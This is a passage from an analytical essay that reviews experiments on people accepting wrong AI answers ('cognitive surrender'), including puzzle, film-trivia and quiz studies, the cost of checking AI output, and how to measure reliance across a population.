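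| Group | Correct without AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but it did not make them use the chat more. They opened it on 49.9 percent of trials, compared with 53.9 percent for people without a limit, and they followed wrong advice about as often. Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender, but they base this on a different comparison, between people who followed a wrong answer and people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. People with a time limit solved fewer puzzles after rejecting the advice, and late answers counted as wrong.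 Running out of time may therefore explain part of the reported increase.

About a third of the participants in the second experiment opened the chat once or never. They did about as well as people without an assistant, whether the assistant's prepared answer was right or wrong. The others' results depended heavily on whether that answer was right. Without a time limit, people who opened the chat at least twice got 80.0 percent right when the assistant was right and 20.4 percent when it was wrong.

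Bonus and feedback together raised the override rate for wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. People also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become more discriminating and not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong answers they asked for, and a wrong assistant did no less harm to their scores. They got 64.2 percent right without AI and 45.5 percent right with a wrong assistant, a loss of almost 19 points. The other group lost about 12 points, falling from 42.4 to 30.7 percent. People who tried harder could solve more of the puzzles by themselves, so they had more right answers to lose. This comparison is rough, since each person did only one puzzle without the assistant.

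The third experiment also asked people to rate their confidence after every answer. They were nearly as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. Within the trials with an assistant, though, more confident answers were still more likely to be correct.

### The pooled result and who surrendered most

Shaw and Nave then combined all the trials, including those of 81 people who had done the first experiment online as a check. The odds of a correct answer were 16 times higher when the assistant was right than when it was wrong. Odds are the number of successes for each failure, so this doesn't mean 16 times as many correct answers. In the first experiment, people answered correctly a little over twice as often when the assistant was right (71.0 percent) as when it was wrong (31.5 percent). The odds ratio also includes the benefit of good advice, so it measures how closely results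 followed the assistant but is a poor measure of how much harm the assistant did.

Press reports give different figures for how often people followed the assistant when it was wrong. Across all the experiments, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it on 73.2 percent of trials. They rejected it and solved the puzzle on 19.7 percent, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong on 7.1 percent. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* used the 73.2 percent figure, while Constantin's article for The Next Web used the 80 percent from the first experiment. The pooled figure is lower mainly because it includes the people who got a bonus and feedback. Among people working without a time limit, a bonus or feedback, the rate ranged from about 75 to 80 percent.

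Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of surrender. In each of the first two experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to open the chat and to follow its answers. In the pooled data, a person whose trust was one standard deviation higher had more than four times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. One standard deviation above the average puts someone ahead of about five people in six. People tended to surrender less if they had a higher need for cognition or higher fluid intelligence, which Shaw and Nave measured with a two-minute reasoning test.

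The evidence on these two traits is less consistent. Need for cognition did not reliably predict whether people followed the assistant's advice in either of the first two experiments, and fluid intelligence reliably predicted it only in the first. People filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so someone who had just relied on the assistant seven times may have reported more trust because of that.

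### Losing "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but people can also decline to answer. In July 2026, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro reported five experiments on that choice, with 3,132 participants, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* or the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

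In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. The live model had failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so for the second experiment the researchers saved its wrong answers and showed those instead. They also used saved answers in all the later experiments. The table gives the share of questions declined in each experiment.

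| Experiment | Participants | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| Saved AI answers | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| Confidence ratings added, no money at stake | 812 in both groups | 17% | 1% |
| The same, with money at stake | | 21% | 2% |
| No ratings, no money at stake | 843 in both groups | 32% | 2% |
| The same, with money and reminders | | 41% | 8% |
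| AI answer shown automatically, no money at stake | 853 in both groups | 35% | 1% |
| The same, with money and reminders | | 39% | 7% |

It is not surprising that people decline to answer when they have nothing to go on, or that they answer once an AI has given them something to say. A participant who typed in the model's answer may have thought she was just passing it on. More troublingly, people with AI also gave fewer correct answers. In the fourth experiment, with no money at stake, people without AI got 28 percent of the questions right, declined 32 percent and got 40 percent wrong. With AI, they got 11 percent right, declined 2 percent and got 87 percent wrong. Of the 47-point increase in wrong answers, 30 points replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a correct answer. Some people had evidently given up an answer they knew or could have recalled, or had asked the AI before trying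 to remember.

People with AI were also more confident. In the experiment that asked for confidence ratings, the average when no money was at stake was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, about two and a half times as high. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5, which fits the statement in the paper's abstract that confidence "nearly doubled".

When money was at stake, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often, but that having AI available would weaken the effect. The results didn't support this. Money had a small effect or none on how often people declined, and the effect was about the same size with and without AI. Among people with AI in the fourth experiment, money raised the rate of declining from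 2 to 8 percent and accuracy from 11 to 16 percent. They also consulted the AI less, on about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

Those people would still have done better by declining to answer much more often. Under the payment rule, their answers lost them about six cents a question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without AI.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that money raised people's willingness to admit ignorance from 3 to 8 percent, compared with 44 percent without AI. This combines figures from two experiments. The 3 and 44 percent come from the second, which involved no such payments. The 8 percent comes from the fourth, where the rise was from 2 percent, and people without AI who had money at stake declined 41 percent of the questions.

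A film question also differs from the bat-and-ball puzzle in that nobody can work out an answer such as the colour of a turtle. Participants could only try to remember it or look it up, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked it up. The experiments therefore show people accepting answers that many of them couldn't check on the spot, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could have checked theirs. How far it was sensible to trust the AI in either case is a separate question.

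### Whether the result has held up

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of Shaw and Nave's experiments by early December 2026. The pair's second and third experiments repeated the main pattern with new participants, which makes a fluke unlikely, but the same researchers ran all three with the same puzzles and the same kind of assistant.

The closest independent test, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Participants first worked alone on 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. Afterwards they could change their answers. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, so some participants got an adviser that was always right and others got one that was always wrong.

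Whether people learned the correct answer after each conversation mattered most. When they did, they came to rely on the adviser with the good record 67 percent of the time and the one with the bad record 21 percent of the time. When they didn't, they relied on the good adviser 38 percent of the time and the bad one 48 percent, which Jones and colleagues treat as no difference. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

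Shaw and Nave's third experiment introduced pay and feedback together, so its data can't show which of the two made people reject more wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues found small effects when they varied money, while Jones and colleagues found a large effect when they varied feedback. The tasks were different and the sums of money tiny, but together the results suggest that feedback caused most of the improvement Shaw and Nave saw. That is discouraging for everyday use, where a person who accepts a wrong answer may not find out for weeks, if ever.

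Jones and colleagues also compared AI advisers with human ones, which Shaw and Nave did not do. Participants relied on the AI 83 percent of the time and on people 65 percent of the time. Some of that difference may reflect trust in machines, but some may be due to better arguments, since the human advisers were other participants and the AI could argue fluently for anything. In a separate comparison, conversations with the AI persuaded people much more than a one-line hint giving the AI's answer. Participants may therefore have been responding to what the AI said, so the 83 percent is not evidence that people stop using their judgement when they see that advice comes from an AI.

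### Limits of the design

The Cognitive Reflection Test covers only a narrow kind of thinking. Its puzzles are short and have one right answer and a tempting wrong one, while people mostly ask chatbots for things like an email, a summary or advice about a rash. Shaw and Nave say that other kinds of task need testing. Researchers also disagree about why people fail the test. The usual view is that people who say "ten cents" could have found the right answer but didn't bother to check. *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) uses response times to argue that unwillingness to think plays only a limited part. If this is right, some of the people who followed a wrong answer would still have got it wrong had they tried harder.

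Without a bonus, participants lost nothing by being wrong, and people who do surveys for money have a reason to finish quickly. Larger stakes might make people more careful, though the officer who put an invented football match into an intelligence report had good reason to check. The setting may also have encouraged people to rely on the assistant, because a university had put it next to the puzzle and participants could reasonably have assumed it was there to help.

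GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less than it might seem because hidden instructions determined its answers to the puzzles. Without such instructions, a current chatbot will almost always correctly say five cents when asked the bat-and-ball question. The bigger problem is that the assistant was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and nearly always in those of Marcoccia and colleagues. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried their questions on three newer models, which all got the hardest question wrong but were often right on the others. Nobody knows whether people would be more or less careful with a chatbot that is wrong one time in fifty. They would have more reason to trust it and fewer chances to learn that it makes mistakes.

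Shaw and Nave also had no direct record of what anyone was thinking. They suggest that people who surrender will give shorter justifications, but their participants only had to type in an answer to each puzzle. They didn't ask for an answer before the chat was available, so they can't separate people who changed their minds from people who had "ten cents" in mind all along. Jones and colleagues could, because their participants had already answered every question alone. But answering alone first makes everyone form a judgement, the step that people who surrender are supposed to skip.

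## When accepting a wrong answer is reasonable trust

Shaw and Nave's main evidence for surrender is that people's accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's. But the same thing happens to anyone who sensibly trusts a source that is usually right. A commuter who relies on a good weather forecast will occasionally leave her umbrella at home and get soaked. Looking at the sky would have served her better on those days, but relying on the forecast was still a good choice.

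Marcoccia and colleagues say a central obstacle to studying reliance is that following AI advice is usually rational. They tried to avoid this problem by asking about film details that the AI nearly always got wrong, and argued that following it then could not be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But their participants didn't know that the AI was unreliable on those questions. Someone who expects an AI to be accurate about films has the same reason to follow it whether or not it is.

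The objection gives a reason to doubt that following a wrong answer was a mistake, given what the person knew at the time. It doesn't show that anyone examined the answers. A person who adopts an answer without examining it has surrendered, even if relying on it was a good bet.

### When following is the better bet

If a person disagrees with an AI and has no way of looking into the question further, she should follow the AI if it is more likely than she is to be right about that question. Overall accuracy doesn't settle this, because an AI that is right 90 percent of the time may still get most local bus times wrong, and someone who is bad at puzzles may happen to know the answer to this one.

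In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot's prepared answers were right about half the time, while people working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Following even this unusually unreliable chatbot was therefore slightly more likely to give the right answer than working alone. Because the chatbot's right and wrong answers came up at random, when exactly one of the two was right, it would have been the chatbot about 54 percent of the time. Participants didn't know these figures, but anyone who had used ChatGPT before probably expected it to be right far more than half the time, which would have made following it seem an even better choice.

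The table compares people's scores without the chatbot with their average scores when they had it, counting right and wrong advice together.

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | about 51% | +5 points |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | +7 points |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | −1 point |

The last group shows no gain. Sampling error alone could move the difference by about seven points in either direction, so the chatbot may have helped or hurt these people a little. Unlike for the other groups, the rule implies that they should usually have kept their own answer when they disagreed with the chatbot, because they could solve 64 percent of the puzzles alone and it was right only half the time. But they followed most of the wrong answers they got when they consulted it. Its correct answers made up for the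 damage, so they did about as well as they would have without it. They would have done better to consult it only when they were stuck.

So these people trusted the chatbot more than it deserved. It is harder to say whether they could have known that, and it depends partly on how much trouble it was to check.

### What checking costs

A user doesn't have to choose between her own answer and the AI's, because she can also check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a study that simulates a population of AI users, gives each of them three options: solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the answer but verify it. Verifying has a cost, so it isn't always the best option. It pays when

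*chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of checking.*

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a figure to put in a memo. Checking it takes two minutes and would catch four errors out of five, and each error caught saves 20 minutes of sorting things out later. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, a check saves 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 minutes on average, which is worth the two minutes it takes. If the chatbot is wrong 10 percent of the time, a check saves only 1.6 minutes on average and isn't worth it. The break-even error rate is 12.5 percent. But if a wrong figure would take ten hours to sort out, as it might in a police intelligence report, checking is worthwhile even when the chatbot is wrong only 1 percent of the time.

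The same calculation shows how little Shaw and Nave's participants stood to gain from checking, even when a correct answer earned them 20 cents and a lottery entry. If a check took 30 seconds and caught four errors in five, it was worth about 8 cents a puzzle, or $9.60 an hour, to someone who thought the chatbot was wrong half the time. That fell to $1.92 an hour for someone who thought it was wrong 10 percent of the time.

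People can also check more or less thoroughly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects to work out how long an ideal worker would spend checking an AI's drafts. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, and one that slips through wastes ten hours. The table applies the formula to four error rates.

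| AI's error rate | Best time to spend checking | Share of errors missed | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 2% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 8% | 0.85% |
| 1% | under 1 minute | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |

As errors get rarer, each check is less likely to find one, so the worker spends less time on it. Any error that does occur is then more likely to get through. The number of bad drafts going out doesn't rise, because there are fewer errors to miss, and under Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find errors, it stays exactly level. In this example, if the AI's error rate were just over 1 percent, a worker who was neither bored nor complacent could miss 80 percent of its errors and still be checking exactly as much as she should.

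This makes a planted-error test hard to interpret. If people accept four out of five planted errors, they may have been careless, or they may have kept checking habits that suit a much more reliable AI.

Trusting an AI too much can still waste more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, someone who takes a 10 percent error rate for 1 percent saves about 12 minutes of working time on each draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall because of the extra errors. Being ten times too suspicious wastes only about seven minutes. It also takes a lot of evidence to justify not checking at all. To be 95 percent confident that the AI's error rate was below the break-even rate of 0.85 percent, the worker would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors. Few people who use a chatbot at work are likely to have kept such a record, so even when their trust is well placed, that may be partly luck.

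People do seem to respond to the effort of checking and the consequences of a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI programming tools, describes experiments in which participants engaged more with the AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), summarizing earlier research, also reports that people rely on AI more when its output takes more effort to check. This is what you would expect if people weigh, even roughly, whether a check is worthwhile.

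### Measuring reliance

Researchers who study AI advice usually want to know whether people's reliance on it is appropriate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured this. In the definition they adopt, people rely on AI appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Twenty of the experiments used a sequence in which participants worked through a case in stages, typically answering first and then seeing the AI's advice. That makes it possible to sort what happens next:

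| First answer | AI's answer | Person keeps own answer | Person switches to AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Appropriate | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Appropriate |
| Same as the AI's | Same as the person's | No disagreement to settle | No disagreement to settle |

A follow rate doesn't show why people gave the chatbot's answer. Suppose 80 out of 100 people give the same wrong answer as the chatbot. Some may have already had that answer, some may have checked it badly, and some may have had no idea and taken the best guess available. The rest may never have read the question. Only this last group has clearly surrendered, but the follow rate counts all four equally.

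In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed right advice 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. With a bonus and feedback, the gap grew to about 35 points. With a 30-second limit, people followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. This may be because the wrong answers were tempting ones that people in a hurry would have thought of themselves.

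Even with a record of first answers, calling every accepted error overreliance can lead to contradictions, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. In many experiments, people with an AI adviser do worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. But researchers find that most of the lost points came from following the AI when it was wrong, which suggests that people should have followed it less.

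Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They count only cases where the person and the AI disagree, and define reliance as the share in which the person goes with the AI. They then divide any shortfall from the ideal into the part that comes from following the AI too often or too rarely and the part that comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

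Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten questions. The AI is right on seven and the person on three, and a perfect reasoner could tell which from the available clues. Anna follows the AI every time and gets seven right. All three of her errors come from following it too often. Ben follows it seven times, which is the ideal number, but it is wrong on two of those questions and right on two of the three where he rejects it. He gets six right, and all four of his errors come from failing to tell good advice from bad. Anna may only need to learn how often the AI makes mistakes, but that wouldn't help Ben, who needs a better way to spot them.

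If there were no clues, Anna's policy would be the best one available. She would still accept three wrong answers, and most studies would count those as overreliance. The two groups seem to disagree about this case. Raees and Papangelis say that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying, so her reliance isn't appropriate even if she does well. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, it is appropriate if nothing available to her would have let her do better. Guo and colleagues' definition is the better test of whether a decision was reasonable, but someone who never looks for clues can't know whether there were any. Shaw and Nave didn't collect first answers, so nobody can use their data to calculate either kind of loss.

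### Trivia players who were rarely misled

The best evidence against the idea that people give in to AI comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and played 24 quiz matches alongside 16 AI agents. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer for points. These questions produced 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

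When teams started with a right answer, the AI misled them into giving it up 1.7 percent of the time. They missed a chance to correct a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, so on these figures they were too stubborn more often than too trusting. Their first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent. An AI teammate picked at random would have been right 59.4 percent of the time.

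The 1.7 percent isn't directly comparable to Shaw and Nave's 80 percent, because it covers every question the team first got right, including those where the AI teammates were also right and couldn't have misled anyone. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams that had been right abandoned their answer more than 10 percent of the time. That is still far below 80 percent, but Shaw and Nave's figure includes people who never had the right answer.

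When teams had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it, which was about half the time, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3 percent of the time. That rate alone doesn't show surrender, because the AI was right in 73.4 percent of those cases and a team without a confident answer had little to lose by accepting. The players also became more selective with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of teams' choices that were right rose from 27.1 to 75.0 percent over the tournament, which wouldn't have happened if they had been choosing blindly.

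Players didn't always choose for good reasons. An explanation's coherence was a good indicator of whether the answer was right, but surface features such as quotations swayed players more. Decisions based on the AIs' confidence scores were right only 52.3 percent of the time. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team rejected the other AI's right answer 64.5 percent of the time. This is also a failure to examine an answer, but the answer was the team's own.

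The quiz players were skilled, cared about winning, and discussed their answers aloud. They could compare two AIs and learn each one's weaknesses as they played. Most importantly, the rules made them commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. The quiz shows that people can use unreliable AI well under good conditions, but someone asking a chatbot a question alone has almost none of these advantages.

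### Getting people to check

Asking people to think harder should help only if they accept wrong answers because they don't bother to do better, rather than because they can't. Several experiments have added a step that makes people stop and think, which designers call a "cognitive forcing function".

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran a study in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and got eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion brought in a theory with invented references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write down why. In the main comparison, of 129 students, those who didn't have to give reasons accepted 65 percent of the flawed suggestions, and those who did accepted 41 percent.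 The students who gave reasons also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, 86 percent against 81, so writing reasons hadn't simply made them more suspicious of every suggestion.

Having to give a reason therefore prevented more than a third of the bad acceptances. Those students had been able to reject the suggestions, so some of the apparent inability was a choice. The remaining 41 percent is harder to explain. Many of the written reasons were superficial, so some students may still not have been trying, but the reasons also showed gaps in their knowledge of the subject. A student who has never heard of a theory can't easily tell that an AI has misapplied it.

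The kind of prompt matters too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before they judged the draft it produced. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't make the work feel more demanding. People thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but this reduced overreliance less. Using both prompts worked no better than using the first alone. This suggests that people need to be pointed at the right thing to examine, not just given more to do.

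People trying to save effort don't always accept what the AI tells them. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice on every decision, and the other got it on only some, chosen at random. The advice was always sound, but participants never learned whether it had been right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, while other people tended to accept less. When the AI advised on every decision, the people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less and less as the session went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the burden of repeatedly weighing the advice against their own judgement. If they are right, people who are tired of evaluating advice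 may reject it carelessly.

Marcoccia and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the effects of money in their own experiments, concluding that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity" to use their judgement. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the incentives only partly restored people's use of their judgement. Those who didn't respond to ten cents might have been unwilling, unable or convinced that the AI was right.

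### How Shaw and Nave reply

Shaw and Nave don't deny that deferring to AI can be sensible. On The Capitol Forum's call, Nave said that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". He identified surrender by two signs together: people do worse than they would have without AI, and they are more confident. The first sign can't separate surrender from trust, because anyone who follows a source will do worse when it is wrong.

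The confidence result doesn't separate surrender from reasonable trust either, since trusting the chatbot would also make people more confident. And in the first experiment, most of the overconfidence was there without the chatbot. People without it rated their confidence about 20 points higher than their scores justified, compared with about 26 points for people with it.

Shaw and Nave put more weight on the people who kept following wrong answers despite getting feedback after each puzzle. But a few puzzles may not be enough to change a reasonable person's mind. Suppose someone has already seen a chatbot give ten answers, nine of them right. In the experiment she consults it three times and learns that two of its answers were wrong. The chatbot has now been right 10 times out of 13, or 77 percent, which is still better than the 64 percent that people in her group managed alone. Most users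 have seen far more than ten answers, so their opinions should change even more slowly. But she might do better to keep a separate record for trick puzzles, in which case two failures out of three would be a good reason to stop relying on the chatbot for them.

The puzzles provide a stronger argument for Shaw and Nave's view. Checking a chatbot's answer about the bat and ball takes a single addition, so almost any doubt makes a check worthwhile for someone who wants to be right. It is therefore hard to believe that all the wrong answers accepted in the paid group came from people carefully deciding that a check wasn't worth the effort. But some of those people may have checked and been satisfied. Anyone who misreads "a dollar more than the ball" as "a dollar" will add ten cents to a dollar, get $1.10 and conclude that the chatbot is right.

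The evidence suggests that people in the paid group trusted the chatbot more than it deserved, and that many probably didn't check answers they could have checked in seconds. Nobody recorded whether people checked, so it's impossible to say how many didn't.

### Experiments that could separate trust from surrender

The simplest improvement is to record people's answers before they see the AI's. Because answering first makes everyone think first, researchers could require it on a random half of the questions. If people followed wrong advice much more often on the other half, the difference would show how much forming a view beforehand affects whether they follow it.

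Recording whether people check answers would also help. A computer can log how long they look at an answer, whether they open a source and whether they redo a calculation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance, and some measured only reliance. A log can't capture a check done in someone's head, but a person who submits a chatbot's answer two seconds after it appears probably hasn't checked it.

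The most direct test would be to tell people how often the AI is wrong and to vary both that rate and the stakes. People who weigh the effort of checking against its benefit should check more when told that the AI is wrong half the time than when told it is wrong 5 percent of the time, and more for $20 than for 20 cents. People who have surrendered should hardly react to either change. Lijo makes the same point about a well-known experiment in which management consultants used AI on a task it handled badly. The consultants worked faster and were wrong more often, but the results can't show whether they trusted the AI too much or had too little at stake to bother checking.

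Lijo has tried part of this test, with an AI model as the reviewer instead of a person. The model checked more figures when he told it that the drafts contained more errors. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none otherwise. Checking less was a sensible response to the false error rate it was given. These results aren't direct evidence about people, but the same design would work with human reviewers.

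Testing an AI that is nearly always right would also be useful, since people increasingly use such AIs, but it would take a very large experiment. With an error rate of 2 percent, researchers would need 25,000 consultations to observe 500 wrong answers. That is several times the number of consultations in all of Shaw and Nave's experiments.

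## What a claim about a whole population requires

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it four times out of five. This doesn't show that people accept four out of five wrong AI answers in ordinary life, let alone that they surrender on four out of five tasks. The experimenters chose the tasks, put a chatbot beside each one and decided how often it would be wrong, and each choice can affect the result.

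The error rate alone could raise or lower it. People may stop consulting an AI that keeps making mistakes, and *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) includes a preregistered prediction that people who see more errors will use AI less. But people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. In the experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when one case in ten was a target. Someone whose chatbot is wrong one time in fifty might therefore consult it more than Shaw and Nave's participants did, and catch a smaller share of its errors.

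### Two shares multiplied

The population rate of surrender is the share of all relevant tasks on which someone adopts an AI answer unexamined. It is the product of two other shares:

*population rate = share of tasks done with AI × share of those on which people adopt its answer unexamined.*

Suppose people in two countries use AI for 60 percent of their office tasks. In the first country, they accept 10 percent of its answers unexamined, so the population's rate of surrender is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percent. In the second, they accept 70 percent unexamined, so the rate is 42 percent. Surrender is seven times as common in the second country, but a company that counted users or messages would find no difference.

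Both shares have to be calculated over tasks, not averaged over people. Suppose Priya does 90 of her 100 tasks with AI and accepts 80 percent of the answers unexamined, while Tom does 10 of his 100 with AI and accepts 20 percent unexamined. Together they surrender on 74 of 200 tasks, or 37 percent. Averaging their individual rates would suggest that they use AI for half their tasks and accept half its answers unexamined, which implies a surrender rate of only 25 percent. This figure is too low because Priya uses AI more than Tom and also examines a smaller share of its answers.

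Survey questions about checking are also usually vague. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. Someone who checks one answer in twenty could truthfully say the same, so this result is compatible with almost any rate of surrender. People may also hide their use of AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

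### Five indirect signs

Researchers can instead look for traces that surrender would leave in people's work. Each trace could also have an innocent explanation, so it is useful only with a comparison that can rule that explanation out.

People who paste a question into a chatbot and copy out the answer will spend less time on it. They will also spend less time if the questions have become easier or the software has improved. To rule out these other explanations, researchers can see whether people also got faster over the same period at tasks that AI can't easily do. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, for example, compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that they have to solve on the screen. That comparison will become less useful as AI gets better at reading graphs and operating a browser. It also can't show whether people checked the answers,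 because someone who asks an AI and then spends a minute checking may still save ten minutes. Researchers would need to know how long a check takes and count the answers that people submitted sooner than that.

The share of errors people catch is more direct evidence. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied people learning online with a chatbot that made factual errors. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, learners had on average about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error, even though they had an incentive and the tools to check. Learners who saw errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for those who didn't.

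People learning a subject may not know enough to recognize an error, and some may notice one without reporting it. To check, researchers can warn the same people that there are errors and count how many they catch then. If people catch 15 in 100 without a warning and only 20 with one, most of the errors were too hard for them, but if they catch 80 with a warning, they could have caught most of the errors and weren't looking.

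Unaided performance can fall for reasons unconnected with AI, such as lost schooling during the pandemic or a change in who takes a test. A better comparison is between heavy and light users who did equally well before they had AI. If AI is the cause, the heavy users should fall behind on the skills they have used it for, but not on others. But someone who is losing interest in a subject may both use AI more and learn less, so assigning access to AI at random would be better still. A fall in unaided performance would mainly support the erosion claim, not the prevalence claim.

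Students often did better at home than in exams long before chatbots existed. They had textbooks and more time, and some of them cheated. A gap between unsupervised and supervised work is therefore weak evidence that people use AI when nobody is watching. The gap would be good evidence if it had widened after chatbots arrived, and only on tasks that chatbots can do, because exam nerves couldn't explain that pattern. But it still wouldn't show whether people examine the answers. A teacher could learn more about that by asking students to explain their homework the next day.

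The last sign is that people's work becomes more alike. Shaw told The Capitol Forum that his students' emails have lost their individual quirks and now give a long list of reasons for a simple request. But a student may have decided what to say and used a chatbot only for the wording. Correct answers also tend to resemble each other, so shared mistakes are more informative. Thirty students who make the same unusual error probably got it from a chatbot if the chatbot makes it too and students who attended the same lectures without using one don't. Even so, Nave said on the same call that what happens in the student's mind is a "black box".

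### What rival explanations predict

The table sets out what surrender and four other explanations predict for these signs. The gap is how much better people do when unsupervised.

| Explanation | Time on tasks AI can do | Planted errors caught | Unaided performance | Gap | Similarity of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Falls | Few, even when the errors are easy and the stakes high | Falls where people needed the practice | Widens | Rises, with shared mistakes |
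| Offloading with checking | Falls somewhat | Most of those that people are able to catch | Mostly holds up | Widens somewhat | Wording converges, with few shared mistakes |
| Reasonable trust | Falls | Few at first, more if people learn the AI is unreliable or the stakes rise | Falls where people needed the practice | Widens | Rises, with shared mistakes |
| Deliberate copying to finish a chore | Falls steeply | Almost none in the chore, more in work people care about | Falls in whatever the chore was meant to teach | Widens steeply | Rises steeply, with shared mistakes |
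| General decline unrelated to AI | Changes as much as on tasks AI can't do | Fewer from any source, including books | Falls on all kinds of task | Doesn't change | Doesn't change |

A general decline is the easiest explanation to rule out, because it should affect both tasks that AI can do and tasks it can't. Researchers can identify offloading with checking mainly by the errors people catch. Surrender, reasonable trust and deliberate copying are much harder to tell apart, because all three reduce time on task, widen the gap and make people's work more alike. Researchers would have to change the stakes, or tell people how reliable the AI is, and see whether they start checking.

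Unexamined answers count towards the population rate even when people had good reason to trust them. It is less clear whether deliberate copying should count. A student who copies an answer onto a worksheet he considers pointless may have no opinion about whether the answer is right, so he hasn't necessarily adopted it as his own judgement, even though he hands it in as his own work. A researcher could test this by offering him a small bet on the answer. If he had surrendered, he would probably take the bet with confidence, but if he had only wanted to finish the worksheet, he might ask to look at the question first.

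### Planting errors in real work

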